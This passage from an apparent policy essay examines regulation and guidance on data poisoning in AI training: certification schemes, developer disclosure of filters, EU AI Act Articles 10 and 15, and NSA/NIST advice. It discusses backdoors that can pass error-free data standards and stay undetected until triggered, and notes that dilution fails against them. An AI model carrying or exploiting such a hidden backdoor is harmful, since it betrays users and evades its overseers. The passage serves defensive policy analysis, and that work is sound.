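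Privacy is a more serious problem. If everything a person published carried a permanent identifier, anyone who could read the identifier could connect a dissident's posts on one site with the same person's posts on another. Cryptographers can design credentials that prove personhood without revealing a name, but a cap per person still requires a way to recognise that two documents have the same author. El-Mhamdi and colleagues devote much of their survey to the danger of exposing private data, so a scheme that created a new register of writers would be hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument.

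Certification would also exclude people who lack identity papers, a suitable phone or acquaintances already in the web of trust, as well as anyone who wrote before the scheme existed. Filters already discard text by and about some minorities more often than other text. Certification would worsen this disparity if the people who could not get certified came from the same groups.

### What developers disclose

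A customer who buys access to a commercial model can rarely check any of these layers. Most of what developers have published about filtering concerns dangerous knowledge, not poisoning. Examples are OpenAI's statement about gpt-oss and Anthropic's experiment with filtering out information about weapons. Anthropic did not report how much data its filter removed.

Such statements show that a company used a filter. To judge how well it worked against poisoning, a customer would need its recall and false positive rate for a specified kind of bad content, and the results of tests by people trying to get past it. When a dataset is published openly, outsiders can measure its filters without the company's help. Graf and colleagues did this with the filters of Dolma 3, which anyone can download and run.

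If a company publishes every detail of its filters, an attacker can run the same filters on draft documents. The company could reduce this risk by letting outside testers examine the filters in confidence and publishing only the error rates.

### What European law requires

El-Mhamdi and colleagues want regulators to presume that a large model breaks the law until its developer proves otherwise to an independent agency. The European Union's AI Act does not go that far, but the European Commission's first draft came close to demanding clean data. That draft, as reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), would have required training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete."

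A single wrong label would have violated a literal reading of this rule. The wording was softened during negotiations, and the law firm Baker Botts quotes an intermediate version that required data to be "appropriately vetted for errors", which describes a procedure instead of a result. The adopted text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, again requires data to be free of errors and complete, but only "to the best extent possible" and "in view of the intended purpose".

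The second qualification may matter as much as the first, because the intended purpose helps define what counts as bad content. Even so, the word "errors" describes poison poorly. A planted review can be correctly spelled, correctly labelled and even true, so a dataset could meet this standard and still contain a backdoor.

Article 10 also requires developers to manage how they collect, label and clean data, and to consider where the data came from. These duties are closer to what a developer can demonstrate. In its summary on the same page, the Commission omits the qualification and says that datasets must be "free of errors", but adds that the summary is not legally binding.

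The European Commission's *Article 15* requires technical solutions to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data (data poisoning). It also covers the poisoning of pre-trained components, so a developer who builds on someone else's model has to consider that model's history. The measures must suit the risk, but the article sets no maximum number of poisoned documents.

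Both articles cover only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and not chatbots in general. They do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. *Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu confirms both dates for the provision on poisoning.

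Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines the Article 55 requirements for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The general-purpose duties do not include the rule about error-free data, so the billion-document web crawls used to train today's chatbots fall outside that rule unless they become part of a high-risk system.

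### What security agencies advise

The relevant documents in the United States are voluntary guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, gives researchers and companies a common vocabulary for attacks, including poisoning, and mitigations. The NSA (2025) released more practical joint guidance on 22 May 2025, mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work.

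The NSA guidance sets a strict standard but acknowledges that nobody knows how to meet it. It says that successful data management must ensure that data are "free from malicious, unwanted, and unauthorized content", but later calls filtering data for large models "a best-effort endeavor" and says that prescribing precise methods is currently impractical.

The certificates it recommends are also narrower than that opening standard. Under the guidance, customers should ask suppliers to attest that their data and models are free from "known compromised data". A supplier can check this against a list, as LAION did with fingerprints of illegal images, but the attestation can be true even if unknown poison remains. The guidance sets a higher standard for the people who first assemble a dataset, who should certify, to the best of their ability, that it contains no malicious or inaccurate material.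 Nobody could honestly certify this for a web crawl without that qualifier.

Some of the agencies' technical advice now looks doubtful. They suggest adding enough good data to outweigh a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that dilution did little against a simple backdoor, and in the experiments of Clarke and colleagues, certain kinds of clean data even made the poison effective. More good data may still help against a general decline in quality.

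The guidance also suggests that a sudden change in a system's performance points to an attack, while a gradual change points to ordinary drift, which happens as real-world data comes to differ from the training data. A backdoor need not cause either change, so a model's performance may look normal until an attacker first uses the backdoor.

The agencies' other recommendations are sounder. They advise combining several models so that if poison corrupts a few, the rest can outvote them. Certified training is based on the same idea. They want developers of large models to provide evidence, such as test results, that their filters work. They also advise organisations that cannot properly check a web-crawled dataset not to use one until a trust infrastructure exists. Few companies that use chatbots avoid such data, because the models they buy have usually been trained on it.
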